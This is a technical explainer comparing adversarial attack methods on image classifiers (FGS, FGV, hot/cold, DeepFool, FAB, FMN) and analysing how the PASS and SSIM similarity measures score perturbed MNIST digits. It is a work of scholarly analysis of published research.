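When distortion is measured by the L2 norm, the perturbation with the largest predicted rise in the loss points exactly along the gradient. The predicted rise is the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry, which is the dot product of the perturbation and the gradient. This equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The gradient's length is fixed and the L2 limit caps the perturbation's length, so the rise is largest when the perturbation has the maximum length allowed and the cosine is 1, which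 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

Take the three-pixel image with gradient entries of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.001, for which an FGS step of 0.25 raised the predicted loss by about 0.175. FGV can achieve the same rise with these changes:

| Method | Changes to the three pixels | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| FGV | +0.302, −0.121, +0.001 | 0.325 | 0.302 |

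FGV has the smaller L2 norm because it barely changes the third pixel, which contributes almost nothing. It has the larger L∞ norm because it changes the first pixel more. Which direction is better depends on which norm the attacker wants to keep small. As with FGS, the proof covers only the predicted loss.

Rounding to whole grey levels affects FGV more than FGS. If FGV changes the pixel with the largest gradient by 22 levels, any pixel with less than 1/44 of that gradient should change by less than half a level. Rounding then restores its original value, so much of a digit's background may stay black.

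Rozsa, Günther and Boult used FGV to make VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, classify a tiger shark as a white shark by changing only a small fraction of the image's colour values. The perturbation had an L∞ norm of 1 grey level and an L2 norm of 15.84. If each changed value moved by exactly one level, the number of changed values is the square of the L2 norm, or about 251. The image contains 150,528 colour values, so more than 99.8% of them would be unchanged.

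### The hot/cold method

FGS and FGV yield at most two adversarial digits for each original, and neither lets the attacker choose which wrong class to target. Rozsa and colleagues developed the hot/cold method to produce more varied examples for training. It labels one wrong class "hot" and the correct class "cold", then looks for a direction that raises the hot score and lowers the cold score.

The method starts from a target vector with ten entries, one for each class score:

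- the entry for the hot class is the absolute value of its score
- the entry for the cold class is its score with the sign reversed
- the other eight entries are zero

The absolute value is needed because an unlikely class may have a negative score, and a negative entry would push the image away from that class. Rozsa and colleagues report that any positive number for the hot class and any negative number for the cold class gives a useful direction. They used the class scores because these generally worked well.

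Backpropagation then carries the target vector from the class scores down to the pixels. Caffe normally starts this calculation only from the top layer, so Rozsa and colleagues deleted the few lines of code that enforce this restriction. When the calculation starts from the class scores, the result is the sum of the scores' gradients, each weighted by its entry in the target vector.

The earlier 9 scored 6 for "nine", 4 for "four" and 0 for the other digits. The target vector for pushing it towards a 4 has 4 in the place for "four", −6 in the place for "nine" and 0 elsewhere. The direction is 4 times the gradient of the "four" score minus 6 times the gradient of the "nine" score. If brightening one pixel by a grey level raises the "four" score by 0.01 and lowers the "nine" score by 0.02, the entry for that pixel is 4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.02 = 0.16, so the attack brightens it. If brightening another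 pixel by a grey level raises both scores by 0.01, its entry is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so the attack darkens it slightly.

HC1 pushes the image towards the wrong class with the highest score, HC2 towards the next highest, and so on up to HC9. The search along each direction is the same as for FGS and stops at any misclassification, so an image pushed towards one wrong digit may be classified as a different wrong digit first.

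HC1 often resembles FGV. For the 9 in the example, the gradient of the loss gives the "nine" score a weight of −0.134, the "four" score a weight of 0.117, and every other score a weight of 0.002. FGV therefore also mostly pushes the image from "nine" to "four", in slightly different proportions from HC1. Rozsa and colleagues printed a real 9 that shows this similarity. The table converts their L2 figures, which they divided by the number of pixels, back into full norms in grey levels.

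| Method | New label | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 4 | 22 | 154 |
| HC1 | 4 | 22 | 155 |
| HC2 | 2 | 24 | 187 |

HC1 needed almost the same amount of change as FGV to produce the same mistake. HC2 needed a change about a fifth larger by the L2 norm and produced a different mistake, which gave Rozsa and colleagues the variety they wanted.

The hot/cold method also has an advantage when the network is overconfident, because it starts from the class scores before softmax and so avoids the rounding that can reduce the gradient of the loss to zero. When Rozsa, Günther and Boult tested FGS, FGV and HC1 on eight networks that classify photographs, all three usually succeeded, but only HC1 came close to a 100% success rate on every network.

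### Attacks that search in every direction

FGS, FGV and the hot/cold method each compute a direction at the original digit and move only along it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation, in any direction, that makes the network give a wrong answer. Croce and Hein note that this problem is NP-hard for non-trivial networks, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Exact methods exist for networks of rectified linear units, but they are too slow for large networks, so most attacks approximate the solution.

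DeepFool, one of the earliest such attacks, estimates how far the image is from the boundary of each wrong class. It divides the correct class's lead over that class by how much the lead can shrink per unit of distance. For the same 9, suppose the lead of 2 points over "four" can shrink by 2 points per unit, and the lead of 6 points over "two" can shrink by 10. The estimated distances are 1 and 0.6, so "two" is closer even though it has a lower score than "four", which HC1 would have aimed for.

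DeepFool moves to the nearest estimated boundary, clips the pixels, and repeats the calculation from the new position until the label changes. This lets it change direction when the gradient changes. However, it calculates each step from the current image without accounting for the distance to the original, and it stops at the first wrong answer, even if the path there was indirect. Croce and Hein describe it as very fast but poor at finding small perturbations.

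The Carlini–Wagner attack, which resembles the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues, minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the correct class's remaining lead. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) explain that this is slow because each image needs its own value of c, and the attack has to run again for every value it tries.

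Croce and Hein designed the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) to correct the faults of DeepFool. At each step, FAB finds two points on the estimated boundary, the one nearest to the current image and the one nearest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two. It applies the black and white limits on pixel values when calculating these points, whereas DeepFool applies them only afterwards, by clipping. When FAB finds a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and looks for a closer one. It finishes with a short search on the line between its best image and the original, much like the binary search of Rozsa and colleagues. It can also restart from random points near the original, in case the first attempt led to a poor part of the boundary.

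The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from Pintor and colleagues, alternates between changing the image and changing the limit on the perturbation's size. It takes a gradient step towards a wrong answer and pulls the result back inside the current limit. FMN then tightens the limit if the image fools the network and loosens it if not. The adjustments get smaller over time, so the image settles close to the decision boundary. Like the hot/cold method and FAB, FMN uses class scores rather than the softmax loss.

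### Distances on MNIST

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on three MNIST networks, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, a layout similar to LeNet's. The table gives the average perturbation norms on the 0–1 scale, with the L∞ norms also in grey levels. The averages cover only digits that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

| Network | L∞, DeepFool | L∞, FAB | L2, DeepFool | L2, Carlini–Wagner | L2, FAB |
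|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.078 (20 levels) | 0.066 (17 levels) | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Trained to resist L∞ attacks | 0.508 (130 levels) | 0.326 (83 levels) | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| Trained to resist L2 attacks | 0.249 (63 levels) | 0.170 (43 levels) | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |

On the normally trained network, DeepFool, a fairly crude search, found changes only 18% larger than FAB's by the L∞ norm. The gap was much wider on the defended networks. On the one trained to resist L∞ attacks, DeepFool's changes had an average L2 norm more than four times that of FAB's, so testing with DeepFool alone would have made that network seem far more robust than it was.

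FAB does not always find the minimum either. When Croce and Hein allowed changes of up to 0.07 per pixel, the normally trained network kept 61.5% accuracy against DeepFool, 42.6% against FAB, and 40.4% against PGD with 100 random starts. For some digits, then, PGD found a change within the limit that FAB had missed. But PGD has to run again for every limit, while one run of FAB gives the accuracy for all of them. On 1,000 MNIST digits, FAB with ten starts took 161 seconds and the Carlini–Wagner attack took 944.

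The distances also depend heavily on the network, even when two undefended networks classify MNIST almost equally well. Pintor and colleagues attacked a different undefended network, with nine layers, and found a median L∞ norm of 0.134 with FMN and 0.138 with FAB, both about twice FAB's average on Croce and Hein's network. The gap remains when medians are compared, because FAB fooled more than half of the digits on Croce and Hein's network with changes of 0.07 or less.

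The step of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used is nearly four times the average change FAB needed to fool one network and almost twice the median for the other.

### How FGS compares with newer attacks

In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues tested FGS and more recent attacks under the same conditions. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet photographs, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that normally use a fixed ε, such as FGS, they added a search for the smallest ε that fooled the classifier, as Rozsa and colleagues had done on MNIST.

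Their main measure, optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. They plot the network's accuracy against the size of the permitted change, and a stronger attack leaves less area under the curve. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image, and 0% if it fools the network on no image up to the size of change at which the best results fool it on all of them.

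If a network classifies every original correctly, the area under the curve is the average distance that the attack needs. This average is 0.078 for DeepFool and 0.066 for FAB. If FAB's results were the best available and a change of 0.2 were enough for every digit, DeepFool's optimality would be (0.2 − 0.078) / (0.2 − 0.066), or 91%.

Under an L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, FGS scored 62.9% in its worst implementation, and four other software libraries gave similar results. The best attack, a targeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size (APGDt), scored 97.6%. Both attacks used the same kind of search for the smallest ε, so the search does not explain the gap. APGDt did better because it recomputes the gradient as it goes and tries several wrong classes, while FGS keeps to one direction. FGS also failed to fool the networks on 2.4% of the images, however large the step. It was faster, though,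 taking 7.9 seconds to APGDt's 626.

These results probably make FGS look worse than it would on an ordinary LeNet. Four of the five CIFAR-10 networks had defences, including one that works by obscuring the gradient. DeepFool scored only 46.8% in the same test, below FGS, even though it came fairly close to FAB on the normally trained MNIST network. *AttackBench* does not include MNIST, so it does not directly measure how far an FGS digit is from the true minimum.

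By 2026, researchers were combining attacks because no single one finds the smallest change for every image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new version of APGD that shrinks its limit on the perturbation size as it runs. They divided a fixed number of passes among the attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. The seven attacks did not include FGS or DeepFool.

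Scionis and colleagues compared the combination with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust networks. With 12,000 passes per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks under the L2 norm and on 10 of 13 under the L∞ norm. The margins under the L∞ norm were small because AutoAttack already scored above 98% on all 13. They used only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they measured each attack against the best result in their pool. Even 12,000 passes therefore give only an upper limit on the smallest change, though a much tighter one than the dozen or so passes of an FGS line search give.

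## How does PASS measure the similarity of two images?

The L2 and L∞ norms can be very large for a harmless change. Suppose a digit has a vertical white stroke, 3 pixels wide and 20 high, on a black background. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, a reader would hardly notice, but 20 pixels turn from white to black and another 20 turn from black to white. The L∞ norm of this change is 255, the highest possible value. The L2 norm is 255 × √40, or about 1,613, which is roughly what changing all 784 pixels by 58 grey levels would give. The FGV attack on the 9 described earlier needed an L2 norm of only 154.

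To avoid this, Rozsa and colleagues align the altered image with the original before they compare the two:

PASS(x̃, x) = SSIM(ψ(x̃, x), x)

Here x is the original, x̃ is the altered image, and ψ(x̃, x) is the altered image after alignment. SSIM is the structural similarity index, an existing measure of image quality.

### Aligning the images

The alignment is a homography, a transformation that can shift, rotate, stretch or slant an image, or tilt it as if it were seen from an angle. A 3 by 3 matrix describes the homography. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change the transformation, so only eight of the nine entries are free.

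Rozsa and colleagues choose the matrix that maximises the enhanced correlation coefficient (ECC) between the two images. For any candidate matrix, the calculation has four steps:

1. Transform the altered image with the matrix.
2. Subtract each image's average pixel value from all of its pixels.
3. Divide each image by its Euclidean length, so that both have length 1.
4. Multiply the two images pixel by pixel and add up the products.

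The result is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else. Rozsa and colleagues write the task as minimising the distance between the two normalised images. This is equivalent to maximising the sum in step 4, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice that sum.

Steps 2 and 3 remove differences in overall brightness and contrast. If two images are identical, halving every pixel value in one of them and then adding 30 grey levels leaves the coefficient at 1. Rozsa and colleagues chose ECC because they expected brightness differences and noise to disrupt simpler alignment methods.

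No formula gives the best matrix directly, so the algorithm replaces the coefficient with a simpler approximation, improves the matrix, and repeats. Evangelidis and Psarakis (2008) studied the eight-parameter case in *Projective Image Alignment by Using ECC Maximization*. They note that the form of the approximation and the number of parameters both affect how accurate the fit is and how likely the search is to converge. Such a search usually starts with the image unmoved and climbs to a nearby peak of the coefficient, which may not be the highest.

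### Comparing brightness, contrast and pattern

*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced SSIM on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene. If so, a slightly brightened copy of a photograph should count as better preserved than a copy that has lost its fine detail, even when their pixel differences from the original are equally large.

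SSIM compares the images one small window at a time. Each window measures 11 by 11 pixels, and pixels near its centre count more than those near its edge. The weights follow a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which puts about 83% of the total weight on the central 5 by 5 block. For each window, SSIM needs five weighted statistics: the means μ₁ and μ₂ of the original and the altered image, their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and their covariance σ₁₂, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. Three terms combine them:

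- luminance: (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)
- structure: (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The luminance term is 1 when the two means are equal, and the contrast term is 1 when the two standard deviations are equal. The structure term is close to the ordinary correlation between the two windows and can be negative. Wang and colleagues allow each term to have its own exponent, but they set all three exponents to 1, and so do Rozsa and colleagues. With C₃ equal to half of C₂, the product simplifies to

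SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The window then moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average over all positions.

The constants keep the fractions from becoming 0/0 when a window is black or flat in both images. Wang and colleagues set C₁ to (0.01 × 255)², or 6.50, and C₂ to (0.03 × 255)², or 58.52. They had previously tried the same index without constants and attributed its poor results mainly to instability in nearly flat regions. They call the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" but found that changing them made little difference in their experiments on photographs.

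Wang and colleagues also assume that the images are already aligned. In a window centred on the 3-pixel stroke, a one-pixel shift lowers SSIM to 0.31, so without the alignment stage PASS would share much of the norms' weakness. A variant called CW-SSIM tolerates small shifts and rotations without separate alignment. According to *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the index, CW-SSIM applies the same formula to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's patterns at several scales, instead of to pixel values.

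### The same noise in two windows

The effect of a perturbation on SSIM depends heavily on where it falls. Take a window that is completely black in the original, and suppose that an FGS step of 40 grey levels raises half of its pixels by 40. The step would lower the other half, but clipping keeps them at 0. (For simplicity, each half carries half of the window's weight.) The altered window has a mean of 20 and a variance of 400, while the original has a mean and variance of 0:

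- luminance: 6.50 / (400 + 6.50) = 0.016
- contrast: 58.52 / (400 + 58.52) = 0.128
- structure: C₃ / C₃ = 1
- SSIM: 0.016 × 0.128 × 1 = 0.002

Now take a textured window in which half the pixels are at 80 and half at 160, so that the mean is 120 and the variance is 1,600. The same step adds 40 to some pixels and subtracts 40 from others, with no relation to the texture. No pixel reaches the end of its range, so the mean stays at 120. The variance doubles to 3,200, and the covariance is 1,600:

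- luminance: 1
- contrast and structure together: (3,200 + 58.52) / (1,600 + 3,200 + 58.52) = 0.67
- SSIM: 0.67

The noise has the same amplitude in both windows, yet the textured window scores over 300 times as high. The gap is already wide at much smaller steps:

| Step (grey levels) | SSIM of the black window | SSIM of the textured window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
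| 20 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |

FAB needed an average change of 17 grey levels to fool a normally trained network. With a step of that size, the black window would score about 0.04. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the background strongly influences the average score.

The black column also shows that SSIM barely distinguishes between background changes once they are noticeable. A step of 80 brightens the background much more than a step of 20, but the two windows' scores differ by only about 0.02.

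### SSIM and squared error

SSIM is more closely related to the L2 norm than its three terms suggest. If two windows have the same mean, the formula becomes

SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the windows. The squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixels gives the same quantity for a whole image. In the textured window the MSE is 1,600, and 1 − 1,600/4,858.52 is 0.67, as before. SSIM therefore divides the squared error by the local contrast, so an error counts for most where the image is flat and for least beside a strong edge. In a window centred on the white stroke, where the variance is about 13,900, unclipped noise of 40 grey levels would still leave SSIM at 0.95.

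*Understanding SSIM* cites two earlier analyses that found this close relationship, and questions whether SSIM should be called perceptual, since nobody calls squared error perceptual. That conclusion is too strong, because dividing by local contrast can completely change the ranking of images. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210, a typical change of 14.5 grey levels per pixel. The SSIM scores were 0.99 for a constant shift in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blurring, and 0.69 for JPEG compression. The blurred and compressed versions, which scored lowest, do look worse.

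The same change gives a very different score on a black background. Raising every pixel of a black window by 14.5 grey levels gives a score of 0.03, even though the window's pattern stays the same.

### Criticism of SSIM in dark and flat regions

By Weber's law, the smallest change in brightness that people notice is roughly proportional to the background brightness. Wang and colleagues use this law to justify the luminance term, which depends only on the relative change in brightness when C₁ is small compared with the squared means. The contrast term resembles contrast masking, in which a busy pattern makes an added disturbance harder to see. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) defend SSIM on the same grounds in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* and note that C₁ is usually far smaller than the squared mean.

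On MNIST, the constant C₁ usually matters. If the original window is black, μ₁ is 0 and the luminance term reduces to C₁ / (μ₂² + C₁), so C₁ alone determines how fast the score falls as μ₂ rises. An increase of 2.55 grey levels in the window's mean halves the term. If Wang and colleagues had chosen 0.05 instead of 0.01, the luminance term for the black window at a step of 40 would be 0.29 instead of 0.016. Their finding that the constants hardly matter for photographs therefore doesn't carry over to digits.

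*Understanding SSIM* illustrates the problem with images of a single shade. A white image and one 2 grey levels darker score almost 1, which is reasonable because they look the same. A black image and one 2 grey levels brighter are also hard to tell apart, but they score only 0.62. At a difference of 26 grey levels from black, the score is below 0.01, so the remaining 90% of the brightness range is confined to scores between 0 and 0.01. The score can also be too high. Flat greys of 200 and 230 score 0.99, although the difference is easy to see.

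*Understanding SSIM* also disputes the appeal to Weber's law. The law and contrast masking describe how well people see something against its surroundings within one image, while SSIM compares the same place in two images. In a photograph with evenly spread noise, SSIM rated the dark areas as the most damaged. The paper argues that the noise is harder to see there, but this is a judgement that was not tested with viewers.

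This criticism applies only partly to adversarial digits. Speckling a black background should carry some penalty, since a step of 40 grey levels is plainly visible on most screens. The size of the penalty is much harder to defend, because nothing in human vision corresponds to a factor of 300 between the two windows. Even a change of 5 grey levels, which few people would notice on black, lowers the score by more than half.

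### Different versions of SSIM

Software packages compute SSIM in different ways. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared 13 versions. Some weight all the pixels in a window equally, and some use windows of 8 by 8 pixels instead of 11 by 11. On one large collection of distorted photographs, the rank correlation between the scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.605 to 0.755, depending on the version.

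For MNIST, the most important difference between implementations is how they handle the border. An 11 by 11 window centred near the edge of an image extends beyond it. Some packages fill the missing area with zeros or a reflection of the image. Others, including the original code by Wang and colleagues, skip these positions, which removes a frame 5 pixels wide. The loss is negligible on a large photograph, but a 28 by 28 digit keeps only 18 by 18 positions, or 324 of 784.

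The frame is almost entirely background, where FGS lowers the score most. Suppose windows in the frame average 0.05 and those in the middle average 0.60. Skipping the frame gives a score of 0.60, while including it gives 0.28. The formula in Rozsa and colleagues' paper averages over every pixel, but they do not say how they treat the border or which software they used. Different software may therefore give quite different PASS values for the same digits.

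### How much the alignment matters for FGS

FGS changes pixel brightness but does not move anything, so the alignment has no shift or rotation to undo. The best homography should barely move the image, which should make PASS close to plain SSIM.

Alignment can improve the correlation only slightly, as a simplified digit shows. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are white and the rest black, and an FGS step adds 40 grey levels to half the pixels of each kind and subtracts 40 from the other half. After clipping, the white pixels are at 255 or 215 and the black ones at 0 or 40. The correlation with the original is still 0.97 before any alignment, and its maximum is 1. In the same image, a black window far from any stroke has an SSIM of 0.002. ECC depends mostly on the strokes because they differ strongly from the average brightness, while SSIM gives every window position equal weight.

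PASS may still differ slightly from SSIM. When the fit moves an image by a fraction of a pixel, interpolating between neighbouring pixels blurs the noise. The fit also maximises the correlation rather than SSIM, so alignment could lower the final score as well as raise it. Computing both scores for the same digits would be the simplest check, but Rozsa and colleagues report only PASS.

The same reasoning applies to FGV and the hot/cold method, because they also change pixel brightness without moving the digit. Alignment matters much more for images like those from InfiMNIST, which shifts and distorts whole digits.

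### The threshold and the formal definition

Rozsa and colleagues use PASS to turn the vague requirement that a change be imperceptible into a condition that a program can check. Let f be the classifier, y the correct label, and τ (tau) a threshold between 0 and 1. An adversarial image is then the x̃ that minimises

d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) ≠ y and PASS(x, x̃) ≥ τ

The function d measures dissimilarity and can be 1 − PASS or a norm of the perturbation. The search can cover all images or only those along one attack's direction. For FGS with the L∞ norm as d, the result is the minimal adversarial example, provided its PASS score is at least τ. If its score is below τ, larger steps will usually score even lower, and the attack has failed on that digit.

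The choice of d affects which image the definition selects. If a network misclassifies both a digit shifted by one pixel and a faintly speckled copy, the speckled copy will be closer to the original under the L2 norm, but the shifted one will probably be closer under 1 − PASS. The network must also classify the original image correctly. Otherwise the original satisfies both conditions, with a PASS of 1, and an ordinary test error counts as an adversarial example.

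Rozsa and colleagues say that τ may vary with the network and the dataset, and they give no value for MNIST. In a caption, they present an FGS digit with a PASS of 0.727 as adversarial, so τ for MNIST can be no higher than that. In the captions to their goldfish photographs, they reject two altered versions with scores of 0.341 and 0.663 as failures and accept one with 0.917. A τ of 0.7 would fit all of these labels, so they do not show that digits and photographs need different thresholds. For training on photographs, however, Rozsa and colleagues kept only images with a PASS above 0.99.

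An attack's success rate can fall as the threshold τ rises. If τ isn't specified, two researchers who apply the definition to the same altered digits may report different success rates.

SSIM does not supply a natural value for τ. Wang and colleagues built it to predict ratings of quality, and they point out that people may see a distortion clearly without minding it. They tested it on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs, not on small drawings or adversarial noise. *Understanding SSIM* gives 0.99 as the level at which people generally cannot tell two images apart. By that standard, the FGS digit that scores 0.727 is visibly altered, but so is a black square made 2 grey levels brighter. Setting a threshold for digits would require an experiment in which people look at digits.

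### Changes that turn one digit into another

A homography can rotate an image by any angle, and a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The formula puts no limit on the rotation, so a perfect search would turn the 9 back into a 6 and give it a PASS close to 1. If the network correctly classified the upside-down digit as a 9, the definition would count this as an adversarial success, because the original label was 6.

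In practice this is unlikely, because the search normally starts with no rotation. To reach half a turn, it would have to pass through angles at which the 6 lies on its side and matches the original poorly, so it will probably stop at a small adjustment that improves the overlap a little. But the definition of PASS still allows the half turn, so improving the search by starting it from several angles would make PASS worse at telling a 6 from a 9. Limiting the permitted rotation would solve the problem.

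Stretching is harder to exclude in this way. A homography can stretch an image in one direction, so before SSIM compares the images, the alignment can restore the proportions of the distorted face that Rozsa and colleagues would reject. The fit might well find a moderate stretch, since the match improves steadily as the proportions return to normal. PASS scores only the similarity of the aligned images and does not penalize the alignment itself.

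No homography can close a gap or add a stroke, but SSIM can still be high after such a change because it averages over the whole image. Suppose a white bar 4 pixels wide and 2 pixels high closes the open top of a 4, so that people now read a 9. Only the scores of windows that contain at least one of these eight pixels can change, and there are 12 × 14 = 168 such windows. Even if all of them scored 0, the other 616 would still score 1, and the average over all 784 would be 0.79.

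That is higher than the 0.727 of the FGS digit that Rozsa and colleagues accept as adversarial. If the software skips the border, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.48, although the true score would be higher because most of the affected windows would not drop to zero. A network that reads the altered 4 as a 9 agrees with people, but it has made a mistake under the formal definition, which requires only that the digit's PASS reach τ, not that the digit stay legible.

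## What scores do adversarial digits receive, and why does FGS score low?

### A single 9

To illustrate PASS, Rozsa and colleagues altered one handwritten 9 in four ways, each time just enough for LeNet to misclassify it. The table gives their L2 figures as printed.

| Method | New label | PASS | L∞ (grey levels) | "L2 norm per pixel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | 4 | 0.727 | 13 | 0.990 |
| FGV | 4 | 0.979 | 22 | 0.196 |
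| HC1 | 4 | 0.977 | 22 | 0.198 |
| HC2 | 2 | 0.965 | 24 | 0.239 |

FGS changed no pixel by more than 13 grey levels, while each of the other methods changed at least one pixel by 22 to 24. The FGS digit is the closest of the four to the original by the L∞ norm but by far the furthest by PASS.

The unit in the last column is not obvious. If "per pixel" means the L2 norm divided by the number of pixels, the FGV perturbation has a norm of 0.196 × 784, or about 154 grey levels, which is 0.60 on the 0–1 scale. The goldfish photographs in the same paper fit this reading. Each has 50,176 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an FGS step of 21 at all 150,528 values has a norm of 21 × √150,528 = 8,148. Dividing by 50,176 gives 0.162, the figure printed in the paper.

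The figure of 0.990 for the FGS digit is inconsistent with a largest change of 13 levels. It would mean a norm of 776, but changing all 784 pixels by 13 levels gives a norm of only 13 × √784 = 364. Either the largest change was at least 28 levels, or the figures for the digit are in another unit. They may be the root mean square change divided by the largest change, which equals 1 when every pixel moves by the full step. The norms would then be about 360 for FGS and 121 for FGV. The figure of 154 is therefore uncertain, but on either reading the FGS norm is three to five times the FGV norm.

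This 9 also seems to have been easy to fool. FAB searches for the smallest change in any direction, yet it needed an average L2 norm of 1.00 and an average L∞ norm of 17 levels on the normally trained network that Croce and Hein attacked. On this 9, FGV needed an L2 norm of at most 0.60, and FGS needed a step of 13 levels if the caption is right. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but the smaller changes would make sense if this 9 already resembled a 4.

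### Averages over the test digits

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) report averages for whole test sets in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*. BANG is a training method meant to make networks harder to fool. For comparison, they trained two LeNets in the ordinary way. Each had an extra dropout layer, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, and classified about 99.2% of the test digits correctly.

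The researchers attacked every correctly classified test digit with FGS and HC1. They set no PASS threshold, so any misclassified image with pixel values from 0 to 255 counted as a success. They acknowledge that some of the changes may be highly perceptible. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the successful attacks.

| Network | Method | Success rate | PASS | L∞ (grey levels) |
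|---|---|---|---|---|
| First LeNet | FGS | 90.33% | 0.407 ± 0.108 | 40.5 ± 15.7 |
| First LeNet | HC1 | 99.53% | 0.754 ± 0.114 | 122.6 ± 49.5 |
| Second LeNet | FGS | 91.41% | 0.407 ± 0.107 | 40.7 ± 15.9 |
| Second LeNet | HC1 | 99.77% | 0.752 ± 0.116 | 122.2 ± 49.1 |

The printed 9 scores unusually high with both methods. Its FGS score of 0.727 is three standard deviations above the FGS average, and its HC1 score of 0.977 is two above the HC1 average. A reader who saw only that figure would expect HC1 digits to be nearly perfect copies, but their average score is about 0.75.

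The average step of 40.5 levels is 0.16 on the 0–1 scale, well below the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used. If the steps follow a bell curve, about 93% of the digits on which FGS can fool the network need a step of 0.25 or less. A fixed step of 0.25 would then fool the network on about 84% of all the digits, provided it stays wrong at steps larger than the one that first fools it. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error of 89.4% on a maxout network, so the two sets of results are broadly consistent.

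L∞ and PASS again rank the methods in opposite order. HC1's largest pixel change is three times that of FGS and covers nearly half the range from black to white, yet its digits score far higher on PASS. Rozsa and colleagues had found the same reversal on their earlier LeNets, where FGS had noticeably lower L∞ norms than FGV but significantly lower PASS scores.

The failed attacks cannot explain the gap in PASS between FGS and HC1. FGS failed on about one digit in ten, almost always because the gradient was zero at every pixel, so its average leaves out some digits that the HC1 average includes. But even if FGS had fooled the first network on all of those digits with a perfect PASS of 1, its average would be only 0.46.

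### Noise on a black background

The reversal happens because L∞ measures only the largest change to any single pixel, while PASS averages over the whole image, so it depends much more on how many places change and what the original image contained there.

Rozsa and colleagues note that FGS perturbations cover almost the entire image, including the background. They describe FGV perturbations as more focused and attribute FGV's higher PASS to less structural damage. On a digit, most of the extra area that FGS covers is black, and the same noise lowers SSIM far more on black than on a textured patch. Noise on black reduces both the luminance and contrast terms, as it did in the dark regions of the noisy photograph in *Understanding SSIM*.

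A rough calculation shows that the background could produce an average as low as 0.407. At a step of 40 levels, a black window scores almost zero, while a window centred on a strong stroke can score about 0.95. If 57% of the windows were black and the rest scored 0.95, the whole digit would score 0.41. That share of black windows is plausible, since at least 49% of the pixels lie outside the box that holds the numeral. Many real windows fall between these two cases, with a little stroke at one side, so the calculation shows only that the background's effect is large enough to explain the low average.

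HC1 also changes some of the background, which helps to explain why its average score is 0.75 rather than 0.98. Rounding to whole grey levels removes any change smaller than half a level. That threshold is 1/44 of the largest change when the largest change is 22 levels, as on the printed 9, but only 1/244 when it is 122 levels, so many more faint changes survive. Digits that need a larger perturbation to fool the classifier therefore score lower for two reasons. Their strokes change more, and the perturbation spreads over more of the black area.

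### Replacing the gradient with its sign

FGS and HC1 also start from different gradients. A fairer comparison would use the same gradient for both and vary only whether the attack uses its sign or its raw values.

Rozsa and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of taking the sign with two sets of hot/cold digits. Both sets push each original digit towards each of the nine wrong classes. HC-D-9 uses the raw derivatives, and HC-S-9 replaces each derivative with its sign, as FGS does. The distributions of PASS scores show that taking the sign significantly reduces the score. FGS and FGV allow a similar comparison, since both start from the gradient of the loss, and FGS, the signed version, again scores lower.

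This is good evidence that the sign causes the low scores, rather than anything peculiar to the loss gradient. It is weaker evidence that background noise is responsible, because taking the sign adds noise to the background but also enlarges weak changes elsewhere, including on and around the strokes. An attack that took the sign only on the strokes and left black pixels alone would separate the two effects, but Rozsa and colleagues did not try one. They also present the distributions as counts of images, call them an example, and give no averages or tests to quantify the difference.

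The same histogram includes digits pushed 5% beyond the smallest step that fooled the network. The extra 5% lowers PASS, so a score depends on both the direction of the attack and how close to the boundary the search stopped. The same method will give different average scores if the search uses coarser steps.

Rozsa and colleagues describe the changes FGS makes to unimportant pixels in photographs as unnecessarily large, but suggest that these changes help the images fool other networks. Of the FGS images they made for VGG-16, 29% also fooled VGG-19, a similar network with more layers. With FGV or HC1 images, the rate never exceeded 10% for any pair of different networks. The noise that lowers FGS's PASS score may therefore help an attacker who cannot see inside the target network.

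### Colour images and photographs

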